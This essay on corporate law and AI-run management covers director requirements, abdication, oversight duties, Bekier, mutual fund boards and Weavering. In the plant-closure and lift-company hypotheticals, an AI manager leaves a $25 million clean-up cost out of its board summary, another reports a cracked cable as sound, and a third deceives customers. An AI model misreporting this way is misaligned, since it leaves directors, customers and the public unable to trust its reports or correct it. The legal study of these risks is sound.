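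Financial audit best supports this view because it lets directors with no accountancy training rely on accounts they could not have prepared. It works as well as it does because accountants share standards, so two of them should record the same sale in much the same way. Auditors' tests can also be repeated. If one auditor asks the bank to confirm a balance or counts the stock in a warehouse, another can do it again. Careless auditors may have to pay damages or lose their licence, and in the United States a public body set up after the Enron scandal inspects their work. Audits are still not infallible, since Enron's accounts were audited too.

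Audits of AI systems have much less of this support. They lack coding standards, as Enriques and Zetzsche noted, and also a standard for judging whether an AI manager's decision is sound. Brundage and colleagues want governments to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American body, and the industry to accredit qualified firms. Until such oversight exists, a board that receives a favourable report on its AI system cannot easily tell whether the auditor was thorough, and the audit may become a formality.

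AI has an advantage in repeatable testing, because an auditor can run copies of the system on the same decision and change one fact at a time, such as a customer's age or a supplier's name. This could show that a purchasing system favours a firm owned by a manager's brother, even if each purchase looked defensible on its own.

The comparison also makes the task look smaller. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts and leaves the directors to judge whether its decisions were wise. If a retailer has bought $5 million of winter coats, the auditor checks that the coats exist and that the accounts value them properly, but the directors decide whether buying them was a mistake. It would be unfair to reject AI-run management because nobody can certify its wisdom, when human managers are not held to that standard.

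Auditors could therefore start with narrow factual questions. They could check whether the system received all the records it was supposed to, whether anybody changed its instructions between meetings, and whether it consulted the board when required. These questions have definite answers, and a second auditor with the same logs should reach the same ones. Some of the evidence can come from outside the company. If the system needs board approval to spend more than $5 million, an auditor can get a list of payments above that amount from the bank and compare it with the approvals in the board's minutes.

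## What does company law now require of human directors?

Most company statutes still require human directors. They give much less guidance on how far those directors may delegate decisions to software, and courts have only begun to consider the question.

### Must directors be human?

Section 141(b) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires a board of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". This rules out both companies and software. Germany's Stock Corporation Act has the same rule for both the management board and the supervisory board. Australian directors must be individuals aged at least 18 (Bell 2026, *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*). Britain requires only one human director, and the others can be companies. Parliament voted in 2015 to ban most corporate directors, but the ban had still not taken effect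 ten years later. Armour and Eidenmüller noted that the Cayman Islands do not require any director to be human.

| Jurisdiction | Which directors must be human | Can another company be a director? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | All | No |
| Germany (stock corporation) | All members of both boards | No |
| Australia | All | No |
| United Kingdom | At least one | Yes, beside a human |
| Cayman Islands | None | Yes |

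Even under the Cayman rule, software cannot be a director, because it lacks the legal personality needed to hold an office and owe duties. But a Cayman company can have another company as its director, and software can run that other company. A British company could fill all but one of its board seats this way.

A rule that directors must be natural persons also works only if someone is willing to enforce it. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave its AI system, SKAI, a board seat even though Kazakh law allows only natural persons to be directors.

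### Ways around the rule

The best-known way to put software in charge of a company uses an American limited liability company (LLC) instead of a corporation, because an LLC needs no board. Its owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) describes how this could work. One person founds an LLC and signs an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular system decides. The founder transfers the system's hardware to the company and then withdraws, leaving it with no members. If the company survives without members, it is a legal person that can own property, make contracts and go to court with no human in charge. For example, it might rent online storage from larger providers and sell it to customers.

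The founder's withdrawal is the legally doubtful step, because it leaves the company without members. Bayern and colleagues acknowledge that state LLC statutes often do not permit or foresee a company of this kind. New York's statute allows an LLC to go without members for 180 days, or for another period set in the operating agreement. In Germany, the prevailing view is that a limited liability company can exist without members only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One argument for that view is that a company without members has nobody to make its decisions, and Bayern and colleagues reply that software could make them. But German law also requires the managing directors of such a company to be natural persons, so it would still need a human director.

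In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki accepted that the American route works and found it alarming. LoPucki argued that companies with no human controller would do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over human-run companies is greatest, and that states competing for company registrations would be unable to stop them. An ordinary entrepreneur has little reason to try the full method, because a founder who withdraws also gives up the profits. It would mainly suit criminals, and idealists such as the founder in another of Bayern and colleagues' examples, who wants software to preserve an archive for ever and does not trust people to do it.

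Delaware law may let a corporation do without human directors. Section 141(a) lets the certificate of incorporation transfer the board's powers and duties to "such person or persons" as it names. Directors must be natural persons, but this provision does not say the same of the persons named in the certificate, so a certificate might name an LLC run by software. It could not name the software itself, which is not a legal person. A court might well reject this literal reading. If a court accepted it, the LLC would take on the board's duties as well as its powers, but it might have no money to pay shareholders with a good claim for breach of duty.

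Daeenabi proposes amending the law to let each corporation appoint AI systems and organisations as directors alongside humans. The amendment would be legally simple, and Daeenabi argues that it fits the American preference for letting businesses arrange their own affairs by contract. The case is stronger for organisations than for AI systems, because a professional firm has assets, insurance and a reputation, which an AI director lacks. Shareholders can therefore sue the firm, and it has reason to be careful.

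Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies would not change this rule, because it would amend Title 6 of the state's code, and the rules for corporations are in Title 8.

### What counts as abdication?

A human board that let AI decide everything would satisfy section 141(b) but might still break the law. Directors may delegate tasks but may not abdicate their duty to use their own judgment in managing the company.

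The leading Delaware case is *Grimes v. Donald* (1996). A telecommunications company had promised its chief executive a large payment if he left because the board had unreasonably interfered with his management. A shareholder argued that the board had given up control, since it could hardly afford to overrule him. Delaware's Supreme Court disagreed because the contract made intervention expensive but did not prevent it, and boards limit their later choices to some extent whenever they hire an executive on generous terms. An agreement becomes abdication when it removes, in a very substantial way, the directors' duty to use their own best judgment.

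On this test, a company can become heavily dependent on an AI system without its board having abdicated. If replacing the system would cost $10 million, the directors will hesitate to replace it, but the court accepted that kind of bargain in *Grimes*. A ten-year contract that barred them from overruling the system would almost certainly be abdication. A harder case is a system that directors may overrule at any time but whose decisions take effect before they hear about them. The chief executive in *Grimes* did not act that quickly, so the court had no reason to consider whether a right to intervene counts when directors can seldom use it in time.

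A later dispute raised the possibility of stricter limits. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed to get the approval of its founder, Ken Moelis, for most important decisions. In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for company cases, held the agreement's main terms void because section 141(a) allows such limits on a board only in the certificate of incorporation or elsewhere in the statute. Within months the state legislature passed section 122(18), which lets a company make contracts with current or prospective shareholders that restrict its actions or require someone's consent for them.

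The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision in January 2026 (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, a term is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same thing. The company did have one, so the terms were at most voidable, meaning they stood unless somebody challenged them in time. The pension fund had waited nearly nine years to sue. Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, notes that the court expressly declined to decide whether the terms violated section 141(a).

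Directors still may not abdicate their role, but shareholders now have a clear way to limit a board by contract. A family that owned 60% of a company could use section 122(18) to obtain a veto over acquisitions, and let its own AI system advise when to use it. A software supplier with no shares could not use the section to gain a similar veto. Directors would still owe fiduciary duties when deciding whether to sign either contract.

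Australian law reaches a similar result through the wording of its statute. Directors may delegate their powers to a committee, a director, an employee or "any other person", and Bell concludes that they cannot delegate to an AI system because it is not a person. They can delegate to an employee who uses one, but they are then responsible for what the employee does unless they had reasonable grounds to believe that the employee was reliable and competent. Bell leaves open whether this means competent at the task or competent at using AI for it. The two are easy to tell apart when a factory manager has an AI system draw up the shift plan, since she could draw up a plan herself and would notice a bad one. But competence at the task means very little if an employee's only job is to pass on the system's decisions.

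### The duty to keep watching

Directors who delegate lawfully must still monitor the results. This oversight duty comes from the *Caremark* case, which concerned a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty and said that directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

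The court classed both failures as bad faith, and therefore as breaches of the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care. The distinction matters greatly in practice because a Delaware company may exempt its directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from contaminated ice cream that killed three people. The company made only ice cream, yet its board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety, and management received warnings that never reached the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the shareholder's case to proceed. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) takes *Marchand* and the cases that followed it as a sign that Delaware courts are more open to claims about risks central to a business, and thinks these risks could include high-risk AI.

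A system that makes a company's top-level decisions would be central to the business, so the board would be unwise not to get regular reports on the system's mistakes. But the duty requires little. If directors learned of the mistakes only from the system's own monthly report, they would still have a reporting system of a kind, and a shareholder would struggle to show that they had "utterly" failed to create one.

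Directors also must not ignore a red flag that is plain to a careful observer. Petrin argues that a harm that has already led to successful lawsuits puts directors on notice. He cites the Harvard law professor John Coates, who asked how the boards of Meta and Alphabet would respond after a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms. New harms are harder to attribute to anyone, and Petrin notes that it is difficult to prove a director was at fault when nobody could have foreseen what an AI system did. He also cites Pierluigi Matera's forthcoming article, *From Red Flags to Black Boxes*, for the concern that opaque and error-prone AI may keep managers from seeing a warning in time.

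Too many warnings can also protect directors. Suppose a monitoring system sends the board of a lift company 4,000 alerts a month, and one of them concerns a cracked cable. To prove bad faith after an accident, a shareholder would have to show that directors chose to do nothing even though they knew about that alert or knew that nobody was reading the alerts.

### Why an AI system is not an expert in law

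Directors cannot investigate everything themselves, and section 141(e) of Delaware's statute protects those who rely on others in good faith. They may rely on the company's records and on what its officers, employees and board committees present. They may also rely on "any other person" the company chose with reasonable care, on matters the director reasonably believes are within that person's expertise. A board that follows a carefully chosen engineer's advice about a bridge is therefore protected even if the engineer turns out to be wrong.

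Petrin states flatly that AI tools fall outside provisions of this kind. The wording of section 141(e) supports him, since an AI system is not an officer, an employee, a committee or a person. If filing a report from the system made it one of the company's records, as a director might argue, any saved document would qualify, and the requirement to choose experts carefully would become pointless.

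The same analysis can give directors more or less protection depending on who presents it. If the chief financial officer checks an AI system's forecast and submits it as her own report, the directors can rely on it. If the system sends the forecast straight to the board, section 141(e) probably does not protect them. A company that replaced its executives with AI would lose many of the people whose reports now protect its directors.

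If a director loses this protection, a court has to decide whether relying on the system was reasonable in the circumstances, instead of presuming that it was. The loss does not itself make the director liable.

Australia's equivalent also requires the director to assess the information independently, taking into account the director's knowledge of the company and how complex the company is. Bell asks how anyone could do that if neither the data nor the reasoning behind an AI system's advice can be known. Even without understanding today's systems, a director could at least check the main figures in their advice against the company's accounts or ask an engineer whether the plan would work.

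### ASIC v Bekier

*ASIC v Bekier*, which the Federal Court of Australia delivered in March 2026, may be the first judgment to comment directly on directors' use of AI. The case was about the casino company Star Entertainment and its dealings with criminals. Star earned a great deal from junkets, businesses that bring in wealthy gamblers. Its turnover from the largest, Suncity, rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019, according to *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, a statement from ASIC, the companies regulator that brought the case. Star kept dealing with Suncity after reports of its criminal links. It also let customers use Chinese bank cards for gambling, which the card company prohibited, and its bank received misleading statements about this.

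ASIC sued eleven directors and executives for failing to act with care and diligence. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. Justice Michael Lee found that the former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and the former chief legal and risk officer, Paula Martin, had also breached their duties, partly by failing to tell the board about serious risks. He dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC did not appeal that part. According to Bright Law's *Financial Services and Credit Case Notes June 2026* (2026), the court later ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. It ordered Martin to pay A$400,000 and banned her for seven years.

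The non-executives won because directors may rely on managers unless they know, or should know, of a reason not to. Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board*, a law firm's analysis, explains that Justice Lee also refused to judge them with hindsight. ASIC had argued that they would have discovered the danger if they had asked for more information. He replied that the answer they would have received cannot show that a reasonable director would have asked the question. But he also warned that a board seat is not a "glittering prize" for somebody's CV, and the minutes did not show the non-executives pressing management with difficult questions.

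Justice Lee discussed AI because the board's papers ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived minutes before a meeting. He did not accept that the volume excused the directors, because a board can control what it receives. He suggested that AI might be part of the answer and saw nothing wrong in principle with using it to navigate the papers. But he cautioned against reading an AI summary instead of the papers themselves, writing that technology "may assist comprehension" but "cannot displace judgment". He also wanted boards to adopt formal policies on AI rather than "wink at informal 'shadow' use".

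These were passing remarks, which Petrin labels dicta. They do not bind later courts, because no part of the case depended on whether a director had used AI. They will probably still be influential, because there is so little else to cite. The official catchwords, which Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment)* reprints, include the point about judgment, and Bell has endorsed the call for formal policies. The behaviour the remarks describe is also common. Shadow AI Watch, a website about unapproved uses of AI, cites a 2025 survey of directors of American public companies in which half used generative AI to prepare for meetings, while only 22% of boards had a formal policy on AI governance or ethics.

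The court's grounds for its decision matter more for AI-run management than its remarks about AI. Directors may trust executives partly because the law punishes executives who keep bad news from the board. If an AI system had prepared Star's papers and left out the same facts, the directors might have had just as little reason for suspicion, but there would have been no executives like Bekier and Martin to penalise. Courts could respond by expecting directors to check an AI manager more closely than a human one. They could also hold whoever runs the system responsible for what it leaves out. Bell suggests that boards require management to report when it has used AI for a board paper, how it verified the result, and whether it considers the result reliable. A named person would then have to answer for each paper.

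### When is it reasonable to rely on AI?

Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, doubts that courts can simply apply their existing rules when directors use AI. In a summary of her work on NYU's compliance blog, she starts from the principle that directors must "own" their decisions. They may use tools such as spreadsheets, and they may consult experts because they can follow an expert's explanation or ask for a better one. Unlike a spreadsheet, AI makes recommendations. An expert who predicts falling sales can also explain the cause, while an AI system mostly finds patterns in data. Directors may therefore be unable to tell whether its prediction is biased or unsuited to the company. Langenbucher does not want tight restrictions, because they would deprive boards of a powerful tool, but she thinks the law first needs a new account of how people make decisions with AI.

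Her description fits the prediction software of a few years ago better than current language models, which readily give causes and answer follow-up questions. She anticipated this reply and wrote that language models might make people think they are having a real conversation, but they are not. The stronger version of her point is that a system's stated reasons may not be its real ones, a problem auditors also face. Human experts rationalise too, but a director can usually check an expert's record and ask a rival expert. Directors can do much the same with AI systems from different developers.

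Directors might also be at fault for not using AI, a possibility that Möslein had already raised. Petrin cites several works on this, including *AI & the Business Judgment Rule* (2025), by Geneviève Helleringer and Möslein, whose subtitle refers to a "heightened information duty". Petrin expects such a duty to arise only where AI use has become common and clearly improves results, probably first in risk management and compliance. Another scholar, Patrick O'Malley, proposes that courts ask whether directors used every AI tool that could have added value. Bell finds this kind of standard too strict, because boards often decide under time pressure. He thinks directors should ask whether they have enough reliable information, a question a company can answer without buying every new product.

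Petrin starts from the rules on human experts. Directors should use AI output in good faith, choose the system with reasonable care, and check that it is competent to answer the question. They must also examine the answer critically against what they know from other sources. If a system has forecast the company's sales well for five years, a board could sensibly ask it about next year's sales, but that record would be no reason to trust it about a merger.

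Petrin looks for the limit of acceptable reliance in two American cases that do not involve directors. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider an algorithm's risk score when sentencing an offender, as long as the score does not determine the sentence. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant claimed that a company's screening software discriminated against people like him. A federal court in California let claims go ahead against the software company, on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. Petrin thinks *Mobley* can be read as allowing even core functions to be delegated to AI if the results are acceptable, which at a minimum means lawful.

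Neither case is strong authority for boards. *Loomis* protects a defendant who may lose his liberty, and shareholders have less at stake. *Mobley* concerned whether the supplier could be liable, not whether the employers had been right to delegate, and Petrin acknowledges that the decision rests on anti-discrimination law and may not extend further. The two cases also lead to different results for directors who let a system choose factory sites. Under the approach in *Loomis*, they have done wrong even if every choice was excellent, because no person made the final decision. Under Petrin's reading of *Mobley*, they have done wrong only if the choices were bad in a way the law recognises. *Bekier* and the Delaware rule against abdication are much closer to *Loomis*.

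Montagnani and Passador (2026) ask whether courts should still defer to directors who do not understand the systems they rely on. Petrin thinks AI has not yet transformed directors' duties, but he expects it to in the long run. He writes that once AI becomes good enough, it may no longer be wise to insist on a human decision-maker. Managers would then be stewards who answer for the company's systems and controls, and their personal fault in particular decisions would matter little. Companies would be liable when the enterprise as a whole fell below an objective standard of care, even if nobody could identify an individual's mistake. Petrin does not go as far as Armour and Eidenmüller, who want strict liability and compulsory insurance, because he considers strict liability for all AI hard to justify.

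Company liability is a good substitute for proving that a manager was at fault when an AI system injures a customer, but it doesn't help shareholders whose managers have run the company badly. Shareholders who claimed damages from the company would be paying themselves, because they own it. If personal fault comes to matter little, shareholders will need another remedy against bad managers, and the obvious one is to vote them out.

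### A plant closure

The earlier factory example shows how these rules work together. Closing the factory would eliminate 200 jobs and raise profit by $3 million a year. Suppose the AI system managing the company recommends the closure to the board in a two-page summary. The nine directors read nothing else, ask no questions and approve the closure in ten minutes. The summary omits that the factory's lease requires the company to clean up the site when it leaves, at a cost of $25 million, or more than eight years of the expected gain.

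Under Delaware law, the directors have not abdicated their duties, because they are all human, the decision came to them, and they could have refused. A shareholder would have a stronger argument that they had abdicated if they had let the system close factories without their approval.

The duty of care is a bigger problem for them. The business judgment rule would protect them only if they had informed themselves of all material information reasonably available, and a lease in the company's own files was available. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute talk and without seeing the documents. These directors spent ten minutes on a summary, which looks no better. They could answer that the system's summaries of earlier closures had been accurate, which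 would be a good argument if someone had checked those summaries. They probably could not rely on section 141(e), because no officer or outside expert had presented the analysis.

Even so, the directors would probably not have to pay anything. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care, and large companies generally do so. Shareholders who learned of the plan early enough could ask a court to stop the closure. After the closure, they would have to prove disloyalty or bad faith to win damages. They might succeed if, for example, the internal auditor had warned the board a year earlier that the system's summaries left out the cost of closing sites, and the directors had chosen to do nothing.

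The same directors would be at greater legal risk in Australia. They would have to prove the elements of the business judgment defence themselves, whereas Delaware law presumes that directors acted properly. Bell considers it extremely doubtful that a director who simply adopts an AI system's recommendation could succeed with this defence. The directors could not claim the protection for relying on experts either, because they made no independent assessment. *Bekier* would help them a little, because ASIC could not argue that they should have asked about the lease just because it turned out to be expensive. But ASIC would not need that argument, since a reasonable director would ask what it costs to close a factory even without having heard of a lease. Justice Lee also held that non-executive directors cannot substitute management's advice for their own attention to an important matter for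 the board. If the directors lost, they could face fines and bans like those imposed on Star's executives.

British directors must exercise independent judgment, and Petrin thinks heavy reliance on an AI system's advice might breach that duty. They must also have regard to the interests of employees. If the summary left out what would happen to the 200 workers, directors who read nothing else could hardly show that they had considered those interests. In Germany, the management board would have to prove that it had acted on adequate information.

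In all four countries, the directors would be much safer if one of them had asked the chief financial officer what the closure would cost and the minutes had recorded her answer, even if the answer had been wrong.

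## Would human directors hold real power or only lend their names?

A recorded question to the chief financial officer might protect the directors who closed the factory, but it would not show that they influenced the closure. If a board asks one question about every proposal and then approves it, the company does what it would have done without a board. Sceptics expect boards like this under AI-run management. Others are more hopeful and think directors can govern with very few powers, as long as they can replace the system. Investment funds offer some evidence, because their boards have handed nearly all management to outside firms for decades.

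### Oversight as a ritual

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that detailed procedures for supervising AI, like those in the European Union's AI Act, can turn oversight into a performance. The Act regulates companies that supply or use AI and does not mention their boards. But directors authorise these systems and rely on them, so courts judging a board may start to look for the records the Act requires, such as risk assessments, logs and arrangements for human supervision. Michael Power, in *The Audit Society* (1997), calls checks in which documents replace judgment "rituals of verification". A company can complete every checklist even if nobody on its board can explain why the system chooses one supplier over another.

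Montagnani and Passador imagine a company whose system learns from past performance figures and gradually moves staff from rural areas to towns. Profits rise, the directors are pleased, and nobody asks who is losing out. Months later a parliamentary inquiry exposes the pattern, and the board cannot reconstruct how the system's parameters were set. This board neglected procedure rather than hiding behind it. If it had followed procedure only as a ritual, its files would contain a fairness audit that compared men with women but not rural staff with urban staff.

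Under the business judgment rule, courts defer to directors on the assumption that the directors made the decision themselves, even if it was wrong. Montagnani and Passador think this deference is justified only if AI mediates human judgment and does not replace it. Otherwise, they write, the rule protects "not discretion, but abdication". They would keep the rule and add no new duties, but would have courts look for signs that directors engaged with the system, such as traceable records of their deliberations, a procedure for reporting strange outputs to the board, and documented disagreement with the system's recommendations.

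Most of this evidence is paperwork, which a board can produce without exercising judgment. A system that drafts the board's papers could also draft minutes of a searching debate that never happened. Documented disagreement is better evidence, but it shows influence only if the company then acted differently.

Montagnani and Passador wrote before the EU postponed the duties they discuss. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, delays the rules on human oversight of high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For now, companies must take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who use AI on their behalf.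 This duty may cover a director who uses AI for company business, but the company does not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

The claim that the Act turns oversight into a ritual is a forecast, since the main procedures do not yet apply. Even after 2027 they will cover only part of AI-run management, because the high-risk categories depend on what a system is used for. A system that dismisses workers would fall within them, but one that only chooses which companies to buy probably would not.

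### Taking the blame

A director without real control might still be useful to others as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. This person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and suddenly left the pilots to fly by hand.

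Directors fit this description only partly. Many companies exempt them from damages for carelessness, so they would lose their reputation and their seat more often than their savings. But those losses may be all the company needs. After a fatal lift accident, for example, it could replace three directors, announce a fresh start and keep the system that had postponed the inspection. Newspapers would report that somebody had taken responsibility, although the new directors would have no more control than those they replaced.

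Human directors can also affect whether the company is liable. Petrin explains that, apart from cases of strict liability, Canadian and British law holds a company liable for harm to outsiders only if a human did wrong. That person must be either senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" or a subordinate for whose acts the company is responsible. An AI system cannot currently fill either role. Some wrongs, such as fraud, also require knowledge or intent. If human directors know that the system is deceiving customers, a court can treat their knowledge as the company's.

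A law that depends on what directors know therefore gives a company some reason to keep them ignorant. Suppose an AI system reports to a building's owner that a lift cable is sound when its data show a crack, and no person at the company has seen the data. The owner may be unable to prove that anybody lied. Petrin expects such gaps to be rare, because a court can usually trace the harm to a failure in how people designed, tested or supervised the system. He also notes that some American courts have combined what several employees knew and treated the total as the company's knowledge.

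### The powers that would remain

One argument that human directors would hold real power is that they would choose the systems that run the company. Replacing the purchasing system changes thousands of decisions, while rejecting a purchase changes only one, so a board could have a large effect on the company even if it rarely intervened.

Somebody must also deal with conflicts of interest around the system, which is badly placed to judge its own supplier. Montagnani and Passador compare AI with human advisers. In the *Del Monte* case of 2011, a Delaware court criticised directors who had relied on conflicted financial advisers without questioning them properly. Montagnani and Passador think courts may come to expect similar diligence about AI, and that directors should disclose any influence they have over a system or any benefit they receive from it. For example, a director who owns shares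 in the company's AI supplier should tell the other directors before they renew the contract.

Shareholders and the state also want to deal with people who can make promises. Suppose a safety regulator will let a lift company stay open if it replaces the cables in 400 buildings within sixty days. A director can agree to this, and the regulator can hold the director to it. But unless the board can make the system order the cables and send out the engineers, the director is only a spokesman, and the regulator cannot rely on the promise.

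The same is true of answering for harm. The threat of liability or disgrace makes people careful when they can prevent the harm. Directors who cannot prevent it will instead protect themselves with more insurance, disclaimers and documentation, which produces the ritual that Montagnani and Passador fear.

### Boards that hire a manager every year

The boards of American mutual funds have almost exactly the powers that optimists have in mind for the human directors of AI-run companies. The judges and researchers who have examined these boards were not writing about AI, so the comparison is an analogy rather than one of their findings. It is a close analogy because a mutual fund usually has no staff of its own. An investment adviser sets up the fund, picks its first directors and manages its money for a fee.

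After the initial term of the adviser's first contract, the fund can keep the adviser only by renewing the contract each year, and the independent directors must vote on the renewal. Section 15(c) of the Investment Company Act requires the directors to request the information they reasonably need and the adviser to supply it. The board can also end the contract at any time without penalty, on no more than sixty days' notice. Few companies that rent an AI model have such good terms, and no general rule of company law requires the model's supplier to tell directors what they need to know.

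Fund boards seldom use their strongest power, which is to dismiss the fund's adviser. Judge Frank Easterbrook observed this in 2008 in *Jones v. Harris Associates*, a case about excessive fees, but added that investors can easily dismiss an adviser themselves by moving their money elsewhere. When directors do act, investors may not support them. In 1997 the trustees of a fund managed by Louis Navellier's firm replaced the firm with another adviser, but the shareholders rejected the new adviser and Navellier's firm came back.

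The evidence on fees is more mixed. The finance scholars Jerold Warner and Joanna Shuang Wu reported in 2011 that when advisers' fee rates changed, both increases and cuts were usually large. The cuts tended to follow growth in a fund's assets, which makes each dollar cheaper to manage. They found no evidence of cuts after extremely poor performance, when a dissatisfied board would be most likely to demand them. An earlier study by Peter Tufano and Matthew Sevick found lower fees at funds with smaller boards and a larger share of independent directors. The directors may have bargained harder, or advisers who intended to charge less may have been more willing to accept independent boards.

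In *Jones* (2010), the Supreme Court told courts to give more weight to a board's approval of a fee if the board had reviewed it carefully and with full information, and to examine the fee more closely if the process was deficient or the adviser withheld something important. Montagnani and Passador would treat decisions made with AI in much the same way. This approach rewards boards that ask good questions, but also boards that document their process well and always renew the adviser's contract.

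An AI supplier might be easier to dismiss than a fund's adviser but harder to replace. People often buy a fund because of the firm that runs it, which is why Navellier's investors wanted him back, but hardly anyone buys shares in a lift company because of the language model it rents. A new adviser can take over a portfolio of shares in days, whereas a new AI system would have to take over unfinished negotiations, maintenance schedules and several years of records arranged to suit its predecessor. Shareholders also depend more on the board than fund investors do. If the board does nothing, investors in a mutual fund can leave at the current value of its assets, while shareholders in a badly run company have to sell at whatever price the market offers.

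### Two directors who signed

The Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund, a hedge fund based in the Cayman Islands, shows how little a board can do while appearing to supervise. Magnus Peterson's firm in London managed the fund's money. Its only directors were his younger brother, Stefan Peterson, and his stepfather, Hans Ekstrom, a retired banker aged about 79 at the start. Neither was paid for the role. On paper, both met the stock exchange's test of independence, according to the Cayman Islands Court of Appeal's judgment in *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (2015).

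In August 2003 the directors resolved to check at each quarterly meeting that the manager was keeping to the fund's limits. Under one limit, no more than 20% of the fund's assets could depend on a single counterparty (the other party to a contract). The minutes, almost identical each quarter, recorded that the manager was complying. In fact Magnus Peterson was hiding losses behind fictitious interest rate swaps, contracts whose value rises or falls with interest rates. The counterparty was another Weavering company, which had practically no assets and had Ekstrom on its board. By October 2008 the swaps supposedly accounted for 79% of the fund's net value.

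The directors had a source of information besides Magnus Peterson. An outside administrator sent them quarterly reports, and in 2005 it asked what they would like the reports to cover. The trial judge found no evidence that they ever replied. In November 2008, in the middle of the financial crisis, the administrator's report named the counterparty for the first time, on its seventh and last page. Ekstrom read the first page and the list of shareholders and glanced at the rest. Stefan Peterson said he had missed the line. That December, Ekstrom signed minutes of two meetings that had never taken place. In the months after the report, the fund paid departing investors about $141.6 million at inflated prices, at least $111 million more than it should have.

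In 2011 Justice Andrew Jones of the Grand Court held both directors liable for $111 million. He found that they "signed what was put in front of them" and had consciously chosen not to do their job. He suspected that Magnus Peterson had appointed relatives to satisfy the legal minimum "without burdening himself with a real board of directors". Requiring directors to be natural persons would not have helped, because both men already were.

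In 2015 the Court of Appeal reversed the result, though it agreed that the directors had broken their duty of care, since anyone checking for breaches of the limits had to read the last page. The fund's articles made directors liable only for "wilful neglect or default". According to Conventus Law (2015), the court held that the two men had been negligent but had believed they were complying with their duties, so they did not have to pay. Ogier's *Weavering Litigation* (2015), a note by the law firm that acted for the fund, calls the ruling the leading Cayman authority on how fund directors must supervise.

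In *Weavering*, about five years of tidy minutes recorded supervision that did not happen. At first sight this supports the sceptics, and it also weakens any test that relies on records of deliberation. The directors argued on appeal that nobody, including the investors and auditors, had expected more of them. They cited expert evidence from an earlier case that fund boards seldom asked for the kind of information the judge thought these directors should have requested. Directors could one day make the same argument about AI-run management if companies all rent similar AI systems and no board looks closely at them.

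But the case also shows that a part-time board could have stopped the fraud. Justice Jones expected the directors to read the results, but not to supervise the trading itself, which they lacked the skill to do. Even a director who understood very little about swaps could have questioned those results. Stefan Peterson admitted that if he had looked at the monthly accounts, he would have seen the fund apparently giving up profitable swaps for nothing.

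Weavering's directors, Ekstrom and Stefan Peterson, had control and did not use it. That is the main difference between them and the people in Elish's crumple zone, who take the blame for something they could hardly control. A director of an AI-run company who reads every page and still cannot find out what the system is doing is much closer to Elish's pilots. Courts will need to tell the two kinds of director apart, and the minutes may look the same for both.

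### What real control requires

These cases suggest five tests of whether a board has real control. The board needs some information from sources other than the manager it supervises, and the competence and time to use it. It must be able to stop or replace the manager without unacceptable loss or disruption. Its directors need to stand to lose something personally if they do the job badly. Finally, there should be decisions that turned out differently because of the board.

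| Test | Weavering's directors | Mutual fund directors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | Available from the administrator, but barely read | A legal right to information, though much of it comes from the adviser |
| Competence and time | Enough to question the accounts, but they made little effort | Varies, and many directors serve dozens of funds at once |
| Power to stop or replace | Complete in law | Complete in law, but seldom used |
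| Personal stake | No pay, and no liability without wilful neglect | Pay and reputation |
| Decisions changed | The trial judge found no sign that they questioned anything | Some fee cuts, very few dismissals |

The tests depend on one another. Weavering's directors had independent information but did not read it. Mutual fund directors have a strong right to dismiss the adviser, but it does little for investors if the fund cannot realistically manage without that firm. A large personal stake is harmful on its own, because directors then take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

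The last test is the hardest to fake, but it can mislead. A board might change nothing because its manager is excellent, or because the manager leaves out proposals the directors would refuse. A board could also make trivial changes to look busy, such as moving every advertising budget up or down by 1%. The record of changes is therefore useful only alongside the reasons for each change and its effect.

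### A lift company's board

At a hypothetical lift company, an AI system sets prices, buys parts and schedules maintenance. The nine directors, two of them engineers, meet every two months. The board receives 20 proposals from the system at each meeting, or 120 a year, and last year it approved all of them unchanged.

Nearly all the board's information comes from the system. The exception is a call centre, run by another firm, which takes reports of breakdowns from building owners and sends the figures straight to the directors. If the system neglected maintenance, the directors would see breakdowns rise. They have nothing similar for purchasing, so they would not notice if the system paid 10% too much for motors.

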